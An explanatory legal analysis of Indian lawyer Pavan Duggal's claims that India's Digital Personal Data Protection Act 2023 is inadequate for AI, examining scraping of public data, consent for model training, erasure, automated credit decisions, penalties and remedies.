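# Pavan Duggal on India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 and Artificial Intelligence

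## Pavan Duggal and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act

Pavan Duggal is an Indian lawyer who specialises in cyberlaw and practises at the Supreme Court of India. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act) is India's first general law on digital personal data. It governs what companies and public bodies may do with information about identifiable people. Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but its main duties do not take effect until May 2027. Duggal argues that the Act does not deal adequately with artificial intelligence and that India needs a separate law for it.

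### Career and writings

The fullest account of Pavan Duggal's career is his own LinkedIn profile. As of April 2023, it says he began practising at the Supreme Court in October 1988 and started his law firm, Pavan Duggal Associates, in January 1998. It lists him as president of Cyberlaws.Net since 1998, chairman of the International Commission on Cyber Security Law since 2015 and chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Law Hub since 2018. He also directs a conference on cyberlaw and cybercrime, and lists guest teaching at the National Judicial Academy in Bhopal. His past work includes preparing a petition for Common Cause, a registered society, against three sections of the Information Technology Act 2000, the older statute on which most Indian internet law is based.

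His author note at NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, describes him as a "Senior Advocate" with 37 years of practice, which fits a start in 1988. The title is less certain. In India, courts confer the rank of senior advocate, and both his 2023 profile and Digital Terminal's *Exclusive Chat with Dr. Pavan Duggal on Building Accountable AI Ecosystems* (2026) list him only as "Advocate".

Duggal has written many books. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, hosts a list of them that includes *Artificial Intelligence Law*, *ChatGPT & Legalities*, *Big Data & Cyberlaw* and *The Great Indian Data Vomiting Revolution*. The list counts e-books and paperbacks separately, which inflates its length, and it appears to predate the DPDP Act. The titles alone don't show what he argues in the books. In a 2021 blurb on his profile, he advertised *Data Economy & Cyberlaw* by saying that people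 are "constantly vomiting their personal, professional and also social data" onto digital platforms. In 2025 he made much the same complaint about language models in more polite terms.

### His statements on the Act and on AI

The record of what Duggal has said about the DPDP Act is thin. It consists mostly of a few sentences at a time, spoken at conferences or to news agencies, with a reporter's paraphrase filling the gaps. In order of date:

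- April 2023, four months before the Act. Duggal's profile shows him sharing a post about a "complete policy vacuum on AI" at a time when developers were racing to build ever larger systems.
- September 2025. He spoke at the Financial Express Digital Bharat Economy Conclave, which TelecomLive's *DPDP Act needs to have broader approach* places on a Thursday. According to The Mainstream's *DPDP Act Must Expand to Tackle AI and Data Economy Challenges* (2025), he called the data protection framework still incomplete eight years after the Supreme Court's privacy judgment, gave figures for the fines, and pointed out that the Act does not cover the legal status of AI. Language models, he said, use what people have already published online, and "that's how we are cutting our own hands".
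- 14 May 2026. He gave an interview at the first International AI Accountability Forum in New Delhi.
- 20 May 2026. He told the news agency ANI, at an industry event on cybersecurity, that the Information Technology Act was "thoroughly inadequate" for AI and that the DPDP Act was "not at all adequate". The Tribune's *India needs dedicated AI law as current legal framework inadequate* carried the interview, in which he also asked for an AI accountability authority and clear rules on data localisation, meaning requirements to keep certain data within the country.
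- 10 September 2026. He predicted that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, might arrive within months, and called again for dedicated AI legislation. The report by Chundawat (2026), in *India Urged to Establish Agentic AI Laws to Safeguard Sovereignty*, contains nothing about the DPDP Act.

Duggal commented on the Act itself on only two of these occasions, in September 2025 and on 20 May 2026. In the reports, he cites no section of it on either occasion. ANI quotes his verdict, "not at all adequate", without giving a reason, so checking it requires reading the statute.

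### From a privacy judgment to a statute

The Act grew out of *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India*, in which nine judges of the Supreme Court held on 24 August 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right under the Indian constitution. The constitution's list of rights does not mention privacy, so the judges derived the right from three articles that guarantee equality, freedoms such as speech and movement, and life and personal liberty. They also overruled two older decisions that conflicted with this ruling. According to Legal Service India's *The Long Shadow of Puttaswamy*, the judgment requires any intrusion on privacy to have a basis in law, be necessary, and be proportionate to its aim.

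A right of this kind mainly protects people against the state. A statute is needed to set how long a lender may keep an applicant's bank statements, or to require an app to disclose that it has lost its users' passwords, and India took six years to pass one. The government brought a bill to Parliament in 2019, withdrew it in 2022 and started again with a shorter text, which became the DPDP Act.

The Act calls the individual whom the data concerns the data principal. If that individual is a child, the term also covers the parents or guardian. Whoever decides why and how to process the data is the data fiduciary, and a firm that only handles data on the fiduciary's behalf is a data processor. These definitions come from the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), the government's explainer. If a bank keeps its customers' records with a cloud company, the customers are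 data principals, the bank is the data fiduciary and the cloud company is a data processor. If the bank then trains a credit-scoring model on those records, it remains the fiduciary because it decided to train the model.

The government can also designate a data fiduciary as a significant data fiduciary because of the volume or sensitivity of its data or the risks it poses. A significant data fiduciary faces independent audits, impact assessments and stricter checks on new technology, and in some cases may be ordered to store certain data locally.

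The Act defines "processing" broadly as any wholly or partly automated operation on digital personal data, with examples ranging from collection and storage to use, sharing and erasure. The definition does not mention AI or exempt it. Mandal and Rishikaa (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, conclude that AI developers must comply with data protection law because the datasets used at every stage of an AI system's life often contain personal data. Duggal is right that the Act does not settle AI's legal status, but it can still regulate much of what AI companies do.

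A data fiduciary may process personal data only with the data principal's consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" on the Act's closed list, which need no consent. Anandan (2026) explains in *India's GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked* that the list lets the state process data to deliver subsidies, benefits and services, and to perform any function under any law. The list also covers some uses by private bodies, such as for medical emergencies and certain employment purposes. The Act does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, which is a large omission for anyone who wants to regulate the training of language models.

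Data principals have the right to ask for a copy of their data, have it corrected or updated, request its erasure in certain situations, and nominate someone to exercise these rights for them. The fiduciary has ninety days to respond.

The Data Protection Board, a new body, enforces the Act by inquiring into breaches and imposing penalties. The Press Information Bureau describes it as a fully digital office of four members, where citizens file and track complaints through a website or an app. Appeals go to the existing Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal.

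### The timetable

The Act dates from 11 August 2023, but it had no practical effect for more than two years because it depended on rules that the government had not issued. On 18 September 2025 the minister for electronics and information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the rules were ready and would "certainly" appear before the end of the month (Outlook Business, *Data protection rules to be notified by end of month, says Vaishnaw*). The date in circulation was 28 September, but no rules appeared that day. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2025), a newsletter for privacy professionals, described the delay with exasperation as "yet another episode".

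The Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025 (DPDP Rules) came out in November 2025, after a consultation that drew 6,915 submissions. The Press Information Bureau dates them to 14 November and Legal Service India to 13 November. The difference matters because later deadlines run from this date. *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Anandan and Sharma, 2026) gives 13 May 2027 as the date of full effect, which is eighteen months from the earlier date. Counting from the later date gives 14 May, so a company that is ready by 13 May meets either deadline.

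Kazia and Kittane (2026), in *Building AI strategies according to India's new data framework*, explain that the Act takes effect in three phases. The provisions that create the Board came first, in November 2025. The second phase, due in November 2026, covers consent managers, which are companies based in India that run platforms where people can give, review and withdraw their consent to many fiduciaries in one place. The third phase, due in May 2027, covers nearly everything that most people would recognise as data protection: consent notices, security safeguards, breach reports, protection for children, and the rights to see and erase one's data. Nadkarni reported in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* in September 2026 that the authorities had reaffirmed the compliance dates.

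### Where the Act stands in late 2026

The Board was meant to be the first part of the system to work, but it has been slow to appear. Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, described it on 1 August 2026 as "established in law, absent in fact", though courts were already referring litigants to it. The Kerala High Court faced the same problem in a case about Digi Yatra, the system that lets air passengers board by facial recognition. The petitioner wanted a temporary halt to the sharing of passengers' data, and the judges asked the government whether the Board existed yet to oversee such matters, as IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reported.

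An empty Board does limited damage while the Act's main duties are not in force, since there is little for it to punish. After 13 May 2027, it would leave people with nowhere to complain when their rights are breached. For anyone harmed by an AI system that misused personal data, a working Board probably matters more than another clause in the Act.

As of mid-October 2026, the Supreme Court was considering whether the Act's exemptions for the state are constitutional. According to Anandan, the challengers object that some processing by law enforcement is exempt from the core obligations without case-by-case authorisation. They also object that the government can exempt whole agencies or classes of data fiduciary by notification, and that for five years it can suspend any provision. The exemptions are weakest on the proportionality part of the *Puttaswamy* test. A blanket exemption clearly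 has a basis in law, but it allows an agency to process data without anyone having asked whether the particular intrusion was needed.

Journalists also object to the Act. *DPDP Act lacks clear safeguards for investigative journalism* (Business Standard, 2026) cites lawyers who say the Act has no clear exemption for investigative reporting. A reporter who keeps a digital file on a minister would probably count as a data fiduciary and may need the minister's consent, which ministers seldom give. The Act also narrowed access to personal information under India's right to information law. The government responds that officials can still release such information where the public interest outweighs the harm.

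Duggal's complaint is about AI, and neither of his two reported comments on the Act addresses these issues. His complaint would still apply if the Supreme Court struck down every exemption before it.

### Was the framework still incomplete?

Duggal's remark at the September 2025 conclave is available only in paraphrase. The Mainstream reported him as saying that a full framework was "still incomplete" eight years after *Puttaswamy*, and TelecomLive that it was "not completely in place". Both versions are correct but understated, because the Act was then two years old and had no rules, no Board and no duties in force.

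Part of the complaint no longer applies, because the Rules have since completed the set of legal texts and fixed a date for each phase. But if "in place" means in operation, he is still right in December 2026. If the government keeps to its date, the main duties will take effect nearly ten years after the judgment and three years and nine months after the Act.

None of this bears on whether the Act is adequate for AI, since a late law can still cover its subject well. When Duggal called the Act "not at all adequate" in May 2026, the Rules had been public for six months and delay was no longer the main issue. Storyboard18's *India's DPDP rollout* (2025) had already reported that the Rules gave companies some operational guidance but left AI training in a legal grey zone. Whether Duggal is right depends on what the Act requires of people who build and use AI, beginning with the data they train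 it on.

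## Public data and consent in AI training

A large language model is software that learns to write by processing enormous amounts of text. Developers collect much of that text by scraping, which means copying web pages automatically and in bulk. These pages are full of names, photographs, opinions and family news.

Duggal raised this practice at the September 2025 conclave. According to The Mainstream, he warned that people often share personal data on platforms without realising the risks. He said developers do not ask for the data and say they are "only using what is already there".

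Duggal was describing what developers do and warning people who post online. In the reported remark, he doesn't call the practice lawful or unlawful, or propose a change to the DPDP Act. Another speaker, Archie Jackson of the technology firm Incedo, said that people lack a way to revoke data they have already shared. The answer Duggal attributes to developers is close to a defence under the Act.

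### The public data exclusion

The defence rests on section 3(c)(ii), the public data exclusion. Under this clause, the Government of India's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) does not apply to personal data "made or caused to be made" publicly available by the data principal or by anyone whom a law in force in India obliges to publish it, such as an official who keeps a public register. The Act gives the example of a woman who puts her personal data on social media while blogging her views.

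Where the exclusion applies, a developer has no duties to the blogger under the Act, so it need not notify her, ask for her consent or erase her data. Darugar and Rajkotwala point out in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act* that the exclusion applies regardless of how much data the developer takes or why. It also applies regardless of who uses the data, so the platform that hosts the blogger's post is as free to train on it as a stranger is.

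Whether the exclusion applies depends on who published the data. It doesn't cover what a friend, a newspaper or a gossip site posts about the blogger without a legal duty to do so, however many people have read it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* lists blogs, social media and public directories as places where this happens. The friend probably breaks no rule, because the Act also excludes what individuals do with data for personal or domestic purposes, but a company that copies the friend's post to train a commercial model can't claim such a purpose.

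The phrase "caused to be made" widens the exclusion somewhat. A lecturer who agrees to let her university post a recording has probably caused its publication. It is less clear whether a user has caused her profile to be public when the platform made it public by default. Darugar and Rajkotwala want the answer to depend on whether the user made a meaningful choice, but the Act does not define "caused" or "publicly available".

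The Act also leaves open what happens when a user deletes a public post, a gap that Shaharbanu and McDonald identify in *Legality of data scraping under Indian law*. A copy that a company scraped while the post was public might stay outside the Act permanently, or it might come under the Act on the day the user deletes the original. The first reading seems slightly stronger, though worse for the user, because the wording depends on an act of publication, which deletion doesn't undo.

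Few other countries exempt public data as broadly as India does. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no exclusion for public data, so a company that scrapes it still needs a lawful basis. Singapore waives consent for public data but keeps other data protection duties, and China allows use without consent only within a reasonable scope.

### What valid consent requires

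For all other personal data, a developer needs consent or one of the Act's legitimate uses. European companies can sometimes rely on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the individual's, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that India's Act has no such ground. This makes it awkward to scrape data the exclusion does not cover, since the developer has no relationship with the people on the page and usually cannot contact them.

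Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and the data principal must give it by a clear affirmative action. Consent covers only the data necessary for the purpose in the notice. The Act's example is a telemedicine app that asks for a patient's medical details and phone contacts. Even if she agrees to both, her consent doesn't cover the contacts, because the app doesn't need them to provide medical care.

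A company must give notice with or before its request for consent. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) require the notice to be understandable without the company's other published terms, itemise the data, state the purpose, and describe the goods, services or uses that the processing will enable. A line about "improving our services" deep in the terms of use would almost certainly fail as a notice of AI training. If a dispute arises, the company has to prove that it gave the notice and obtained consent.

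The data principal can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be about as easy as giving it. The company then has a reasonable time to stop processing her data and make its contractors stop. It must also erase the data, unless a law requires it to keep it. For example, the Rules require companies to keep personal data and processing logs for at least a year after the processing, even if, as in the Rules' own example, the customer has deleted her account. Withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

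These duties take effect in May 2027. They will still apply in part to data collected earlier, because the Act counts storage as processing. If a company already has a person's consent when the duties begin, it must send her a notice as soon as practicable, and may keep processing her data until she withdraws consent.

### The research exemption

Section 17(2)(b) gives developers another exemption from the Act, for processing that is necessary for research, archiving or statistics. It applies only if the personal data is not used to take a decision specific to a data principal and the processing follows set standards, which EY (2025) locates in the Second Schedule to the DPDP Rules.

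A university studying regional dialects in old forum posts would clearly qualify for the research exemption. A company training a commercial chatbot might also claim to be doing research, and the section does not exclude commercial bodies, but Darugar and Rajkotwala think this claim usually fails. They see research as work with a defined dataset and a clear objective, whereas developers build language models for reuse in products nobody has thought of yet. They would also withdraw the exemption when a model is later used to score, rank or profile people, even if a human makes the final decision.

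Their first argument is better than their second. The exemption covers only what is "necessary for research", and building a product for sale after the experiments are over does not seem to meet that description. The second argument is weaker because the ban on decisions concerns the use of the personal data. A company could reply that it used a million people's posts to teach a model grammar and took no decision about any of them. That reply is less convincing from a lender that trains a model on its borrowers' records and then scores the same borrowers. The Data Protection Board or a court will have to decide which cases the ban covers.

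### One woman's data in a training set

Suppose that after May 2027, a company offering a chatbot in India trains a new model on a post a woman wrote on her public profile, a photograph of her that a friend uploaded, and her private messages to the company's chatbot. Suppose also that the research exemption does not apply.

Her own post falls within the public data exclusion, so the company doesn't need her consent. She has no right under the Act to make the company erase the post from its training data, let alone from the model. She can delete the original, but the company may already have a copy.

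The photograph is personal data if the woman is identifiable in it. She did not publish it and no law required her friend to, so the company needs her consent, and her friend's permission is not enough. In practice the company probably doesn't know who she is, and if it scrapes both items from the same website, it has no simple way to tell that only one is free to use.

The right to erasure in Section 12 covers only data that the data principal previously agreed to let the company process, and she never agreed to the processing of the photograph. Read literally, the section gives her less right to demand deletion than someone who consented and then changed her mind. She would instead have to complain that the company had no lawful ground for processing the photograph. The Board can issue binding directions and could presumably order the company to delete it, but that would be slower than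 a request the company has to honour.

Her chatbot messages are different again because she gave them to the company herself. Kazia and Kittane explain that the company can answer her questions without asking for consent, since the legitimate uses include data that a person volunteers for a specific purpose. Training the next model is a different purpose, so the company must give her notice and get her consent. Consent must be free and unconditional, so the company probably can't refuse to serve her if she declines, though the Act does not say this explicitly. If she wrote about her sister's illness, the messages also contain the sister's personal data, which her own consent does not cover.

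Suppose she consents, the company trains the model, and she withdraws her consent a month later. The company must stop using her messages and, after the compulsory year of retention, delete them from its stored datasets, so future models will not learn from them. Removing them from the existing model is harder. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical settings, and her messages changed many of them by tiny amounts, so there is no single place from which an engineer can delete them.

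According to Kazia and Kittane, the cleanest remedy is to remove the data and retrain the model, which is expensive. The alternative is to anonymise the data before training. Engineers can also try "machine unlearning", which alters a finished model to reduce the influence of particular data, or filter the model's output. A filter may stop the model from repeating a person's address, but it could still be possible to recover the address from the model.

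Whether the Act requires any of this depends on whether the trained model itself contains personal data. The case that it does is strong if the model outputs her address on request, but weak if her messages only made it slightly better at Hindi spelling. In the latter case, the company can also argue that the training was lawful when it happened. The Board seems unlikely to order a company to retrain a large model for every user who withdraws consent, but it might well order one to stop a model from repeating what a user told it in private.

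Kazia and Kittane advise companies to reduce the problem by relying on legitimate uses, anonymised data or public data, since they think the duty to erase arises only where processing rests on consent. The duty is a little broader than that, because section 12 expressly extends the right to erasure to data that people volunteered under the legitimate uses. The woman could therefore demand erasure of her chats even if she had never clicked "I agree". Public data do avoid the problem, which gives developers a reason to prefer the material Duggal was worried about.

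### Competing readings of the exclusion

Several commercial lawyers treat scraped data as free to use. Mondaq's *Privacy and data protection in artificial intelligence* describes the exclusion as allowing "unrestricted use" for training, including by scraping. Kazia and Kittane also place datasets scraped from public web pages and social media profiles outside the Act, and suggest that this may give AI training in India a competitive advantage. They mention the condition about who published the data but do not apply it to scraped datasets. Real datasets contain plenty of data like the friend's photograph, and their reading is right only for data like the woman's own post.

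The government has taken nearly the opposite view. Ayush Sahay, a lawyer writing for IAPP, reports that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister for information technology, told the upper house of Parliament in August 2024 that the Act's consent duties still applied to scraping public user data. Prasada repeated this position in a written answer on 7 February 2025. That answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025), lists consent among the duties of organisations that scrape "publicly available user data" and does not mention section 3(c)(ii). In December 2025, his senior colleague Ashwini Vaishnaw told the lower house that anyone using a citizen's personal data would need consent, according to The Tribune's *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law* (2025).

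Shaharbanu and McDonald object that the government's position ignores the exclusion. They are right about data that people publish themselves, because a minister's answer to a question cannot amend a statute. But Prasada's answer is correct for public data that someone else posted without a legal duty to do so, which is a large part of what scrapers collect. He also relied on section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computers. Sahay doubts that this section covers pages anyone can open, and Indian courts have not yet decided whether a website can enforce a ban on scraping in its terms of use.

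The government is less concerned about its own scraping. In March 2026, The Federal's *Web scraping of public data does not violate privacy, says Home Ministry* reported that the ministry had assured a parliamentary committee that security agencies do not violate anyone's privacy when they scrape public pages and posts.

The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI), an industry body, objected to the clause on publicly available data. In August 2025 it told the IT ministry that AI companies could not feasibly check whether each person had published their own data. Even data first published under a legal duty may resurface elsewhere, as The Week's *Ambiguities in DPDP Act to publicly available data pose practical challenges* (2025) reported. IAMAI asked for an amendment and, in the meantime, an exemption for companies that process personal data solely to train or fine-tune AI models.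 Two of its members, Reliance Jio and Culver Max Entertainment, held different views, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*.

IAMAI has identified a real difficulty, and Storyboard18 reported similar concerns from policy experts in December 2025, after the Rules came out. But the interim exemption is much broader than the difficulty requires. As reported, it isn't limited to public data, so it could cover the woman's private chats as well as the photograph. The government could grant it under section 17(5), which gives it the power, until May 2032, to suspend provisions of the Act. Sahay would use the same power more sparingly, to give startups and researchers temporary relief if they keep the data secure and stick to a stated purpose. He would also require those who use public data to disclose which categories of it they train on.

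Darugar and Rajkotwala want tighter limits. They mainly argue that including some public data does not exempt a whole dataset from the Act. If a developer combines the woman's post with her friend's photograph, it still needs a lawful ground for using the photograph. This follows from the Act's text, and it is the best answer to lawyers who treat scraped data as a single free resource. They also ask the Board to define "made publicly available" narrowly, so that people don't lose protection because of a platform's default settings.

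The lawyers who welcome the exclusion give Duggal's worry its strongest support. For data that people publish themselves, "only using what is already there" is a good defence as well as an excuse. Prasada's reading would answer the worry, but the statute does not support it. The statute does protect data that other people post about someone, but if IAMAI is right about how hard it is to tell this from self-published data, developers may often fail to respect that protection. Because the woman wrote the post herself, she therefore has less protection under the Act than she would if a friend had posted the same facts.

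On 31 October 2026 the IT ministry launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training, which Hindustan Times covered in *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). The handbook cannot narrow the statutory exclusion for self-published data. Darugar and Rajkotwala accept that the Board can't override the exclusion either, and that limits on training with purely self-published data would need new legislation. Parliament could set those limits by amending section 3(c)(ii), without writing a separate law for AI.

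## Automated decisions, penalties and remedies

A company that has trained a model can use it to make decisions about people, or sell it to others who will. *Liability In Black Box* (Itilekha, 2026) gives loans, job applications and welfare as examples. Two of Duggal's complaints apply to such systems. In September 2025 he pointed out that the DPDP Act does not cover the legal status of AI, The Mainstream reported. In May 2026 he told ANI that India must make "all AI algorithms accountable to law" and give "effective remedies" to people harmed by AI, according to Asianet Newsable.

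### Legal status and liability

A country can decide who pays when an AI system does harm without giving the system legal status, which would let it hold rights and duties as a company can. A draft statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce starts from the premise that AI has no legal personality, so liability must fall on people and companies under ordinary legal principles, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, also holds that AI agents are not legal persons, but considers it an open question who bears the loss when an agent misbehaves despite its owner's safeguards.

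The DPDP Act imposes its duties on a "person", a term that covers individuals, companies, the state and "every artificial juristic person". The last phrase refers to entities that the law already treats as persons, such as the Hindu deities that own temple property in India, so an AI system would qualify only if some other law first made it a person. Until then, the duties fall on the data fiduciary, which section 8(1) also makes responsible for its contractors' processing, whatever their contracts say. A bank that rents a scoring model therefore can't pass its duties under the Act to the vendor.

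So under the Act some person or body is answerable for the processing, whatever the status of the software. In *India's AI Legal Crisis* (2026), an Outlook India article written during the AI summit in New Delhi that February, Duggal argued that if nobody can clearly identify the developer, the deployer or the user as responsible, the victim has "no meaningful recourse under current law". This should seldom happen under the DPDP Act, because somebody chose to put the personal data through the model. The problem is more serious when several companies' AI agents act together and the harm does not involve personal data. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, published a discussion paper on such cases in October 2026. Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a guide to how existing legal doctrines apply.

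Duggal's proposals also place liability on people. According to Digital Terminal's *Global South AI Law and Governance Dialogue 2026 Establishes Structured Legal Framework* (2026), a conference he convened in 2026 adopted a legal framework that assigns liability to those who chiefly benefit from and control an AI agent. Under that rule, a court could decide who is liable without deciding what an AI system is.

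### What the Act requires of automated decisions

Section 2(b) of the Act defines "automated" as any digital process that can process data automatically, whether or not it is responding to instructions. The definition mainly helps set the scope of "processing", and it creates no special duties for automated decisions. It covers both a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by income and a neural network that predicts which of them will default.

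Section 8(3) is more useful. It requires a data fiduciary to ensure that personal data is complete, accurate and consistent if the fiduciary is likely to use it to make a decision that affects the data principal. The duty applies whether a person or an AI model makes the decision. The wording is strict because the fiduciary must "ensure" accuracy, whereas the Act's security duty requires only "reasonable" safeguards.

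But the duty applies to the data, not the model, so a lender could hold accurate records and still use a model that gives lower scores to everyone from a poor district. One could argue that the score is itself personal data, because it is about an identifiable person, and so must be accurate. That argument works if the software miscalculated the score, but it is much weaker if the score is a prediction, because a forecast that someone has a 30% chance of defaulting isn't inaccurate merely because she would have repaid.

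Under section 17(3), the government can also exempt data fiduciaries it chooses, including startups, from section 8(3) and from the right of access in section 11, considering the volume and nature of their data. A lending startup exempted from both would have no duty under these sections to check an applicant's data or tell her what data it held.

Rule 13(3) of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's DPDP Rules also requires significant data fiduciaries to use due diligence to verify that their technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are not likely to pose a risk to data principals' rights. This is the closest the Rules come to regulating AI directly, though the drafters seem to have had social media in mind. The rule covers software for hosting, displaying, uploading, modifying, publishing, transmitting, storing, updating or sharing personal data. The list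 omits "use", which appears in the Act's definition of processing, so a bank could argue that the rule doesn't cover a model that only scores applicants.

The Rules also leave unclear which rights the software must not endanger. An unfair score may count as endangering them if they include the constitutional right to equality, but may not if they are only the rights in the Act, such as access and correction. The main findings of a significant data fiduciary's yearly audit and impact assessment go to the Data Protection Board, but the rule does not require publication.

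Neither the Act nor the Rules give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision or to human review of it. Section 11 entitles a data principal to a summary of her data and of what the fiduciary does with it, which might reveal that a bank scored her but not why she scored badly. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it or the person explicitly agreed, but she can then ask for human intervention and contest the result. Duggal complained in his *Outlook India* article that India has no "transparency or explainability requirement" for people who want to challenge an AI system's decision. He is right about the DPDP Act, and this criticism is stronger than the one about legal status.

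### The penalties

The Mainstream reported Duggal as saying that violations attract a minimum fine of ₹50 crore and a maximum of ₹250 crore. A crore is ten million, so the upper figure is 2.5 billion rupees, or about $29 million at 2025 exchange rates. He has the maximum right and the minimum wrong. The Schedule to the Government of India's Act contains only ceilings:

| Breach | Highest penalty |
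|---|---|
| Failure to take reasonable security safeguards | ₹250 crore |
| Failure to report a data breach to the Board or the people affected | ₹200 crore |
| Breach of the extra duties concerning children | ₹200 crore |
| Breach of the extra duties of significant data fiduciaries | ₹150 crore |
| Breach of a data principal's own duties | ₹10,000 |
| Breach of an undertaking that the Board has accepted | The ceiling for the original breach |
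| Any other breach of the Act or Rules | ₹50 crore |

The maximum penalty for the residual category, which includes breaches of the accuracy duty, is ₹50 crore. The Board could fine a company ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) for such a breach, or nothing. Section 33 allows a penalty only if the breach is "significant", and even then does not require one. The Board must consider matters such as the gravity of the breach, whether the company profited from it, and the penalty's likely effect on the company.

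Telangana Today's *Entities violating digital data protection norms to face penalty* (2023) had already given the same mistaken minimum fine when the government introduced the bill. Duggal went further by saying that the Board usually levies the minimum. In September 2025 there was no Board and no power to fine, so no such practice existed.

Duggal correctly said that fines go to the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account, under section 34. He also said that the government can sell assets to recover a fine, but the Act has no such clause. The closest is section 30, which lets the appellate tribunal enforce its orders like a civil court's decrees, and Indian courts can enforce decrees by selling property.

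### Compensation

Fox Mandal's *The DPDP Act's Penalty Regime* treats the penalties as deterrents, not compensation for data principals. The Act does not entitle victims to compensation or a share of the fine. The Board can send a dispute to mediation, where a company might agree to pay compensation, but the Board has no express power to order it.

The older Information Technology Act does provide for compensation. Under section 43A, a company must pay damages, with no statutory maximum, if its negligent security for sensitive personal data causes wrongful loss or gain. Mandal and Rishikaa report that the officers who decide these cases seldom order compensation, and that published awards have ranged from ₹50,000 to ₹1.3 crore.

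Section 44(2) of the DPDP Act deletes section 43A of the Information Technology Act from May 2027. The government told Parliament that the data rules made under the older Act also remain in force until then. After that, someone whose bank leaks her records can ask the Board to fine the bank up to ₹250 crore, but she will have no statutory claim to damages. People whose data leaked earlier can probably still claim, since Indian law normally preserves rights that arose before a repeal.

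A victim might try an ordinary civil suit instead. Section 39 bars civil courts from any matter "for which the Board is empowered", and a company would argue that this covers every breach of the Act. The victim could reply that a claim for damages isn't such a matter, because the Board has no power to award them. Her reading seems at least as good as the company's, especially as section 38 preserves other laws, but she would have to pay a lawyer to test it in court.

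### A refused loan

*The End of Algorithmic Colonialism* (Duggal, 2026) lists wrongly refused credit among the AI harms that existing international agreements leave without a remedy. Duggal did not analyse what would happen in such a case under the DPDP Act.

Suppose a tailor applies for a bank loan in 2028. The bank obtains her credit history, which includes an unpaid debt belonging to another woman with the same name. The bank's model gives the tailor a low score and rejects her within seconds, so she borrows elsewhere at a higher rate and pays an extra ₹60,000 in interest.

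She will first have difficulty discovering the error, because the Act does not require the bank to tell her why it refused. If she suspects something, she can ask for a summary of her data and the names of those the bank shared it with. If she spots the debt, she can require the bank to correct its record, but the bank need not reconsider the loan.

To go further, she must complain to the bank, which has up to ninety days to respond. She can approach the Board only after that. The Board decides whether there are grounds for an inquiry, and it can summon witnesses and inspect the bank's data and documents. ThePrint reports that inquiries should take six months, though the Board can extend them by three months at a time. The bank then has sixty days to appeal, and if it does, the tribunal should try to decide within another six months. Without extensions, the process could take about seventeen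 months from her first complaint.

The tailor has a good case under section 8(3), because the data was wrong and the bank used it to make a decision about her. The bank would probably say that it relied on a credit bureau, which might reduce the penalty but doesn't obviously excuse the breach. The harder issue is whether one mistaken debt is "significant". It would clearly be significant if the bank's software had confused thousands of customers who share a name.

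Suppose a bank's software wrongly judges a tailor using an inaccurate record, and she loses ₹60,000. If the Data Protection Board fines the bank ₹1 crore, the whole sum goes to the Consolidated Fund of India. The tailor gets her record corrected but no compensation. Section 43A of the Information Technology Act would not have helped her either, because it concerns negligent security and nobody stole or leaked her data. Its repeal hurts victims of leaks, but people whom software judges wrongly never had much of a claim under it.

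Now suppose the data was correct and the model rejected her because few tailors in its training data had repaid their loans. She would have no complaint under section 8(3). She might never learn the reason, and if she did, she would have to look outside the Act for a remedy.

### The proposed accountability authority

Duggal proposed a National AI Accountability Authority in the ANI interview. In his *Outlook India* article he asked for a dedicated authority to consolidate AI governance across ministries.

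The most detailed proposals come from the International AI Accountability Forum, which he founded in May 2026. Digital Terminal's *International AI Accountability Forum Concluded Successfully with Landmark Global AI Governance Resolutions*, which reads like a press release, describes a compact under which states would set up such authorities and require impact assessments. The compact would also reverse the burden of proof, requiring a company to show that its AI did not cause the harm. A separate declaration includes the rights to receive an explanation, contest a decision and obtain a remedy. Duggal called on states to create their authorities within twenty-four months. None of these documents binds a government that has not adopted it.

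The reversed burden of proof and the right to an explanation would probably help the tailor more than a new office would. She could find out why the model rejected her, and the bank would have to defend the result. A court or the existing Board could apply both rules if Parliament enacted them.

These accounts do not set out the authority's powers, so it is unclear whether the authority could fine companies or order them to compensate victims or withdraw a model. It is also unclear whether government departments would answer to it, and whether the tailor should complain to it or to the Data Protection Board. "All AI algorithms" would include spam filters, which fits poorly with the "minimal regulation" that Duggal recommended in the same interview.

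### Whether existing bodies could do the work

Some lawyers think India can govern AI through its existing institutions. In *India's AI Governance Regime*, Krishnamurthy (2026) argues that strong sector frameworks can provide accountability without a standalone AI Act. In *Human Responsibility in the Age of Algorithms*, Menezes (2026) describes a system in which courts adapt doctrines such as negligence while regulators oversee their own industries. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected the Reserve Bank of India and the telecoms regulator to play an important part in shaping AI policy.

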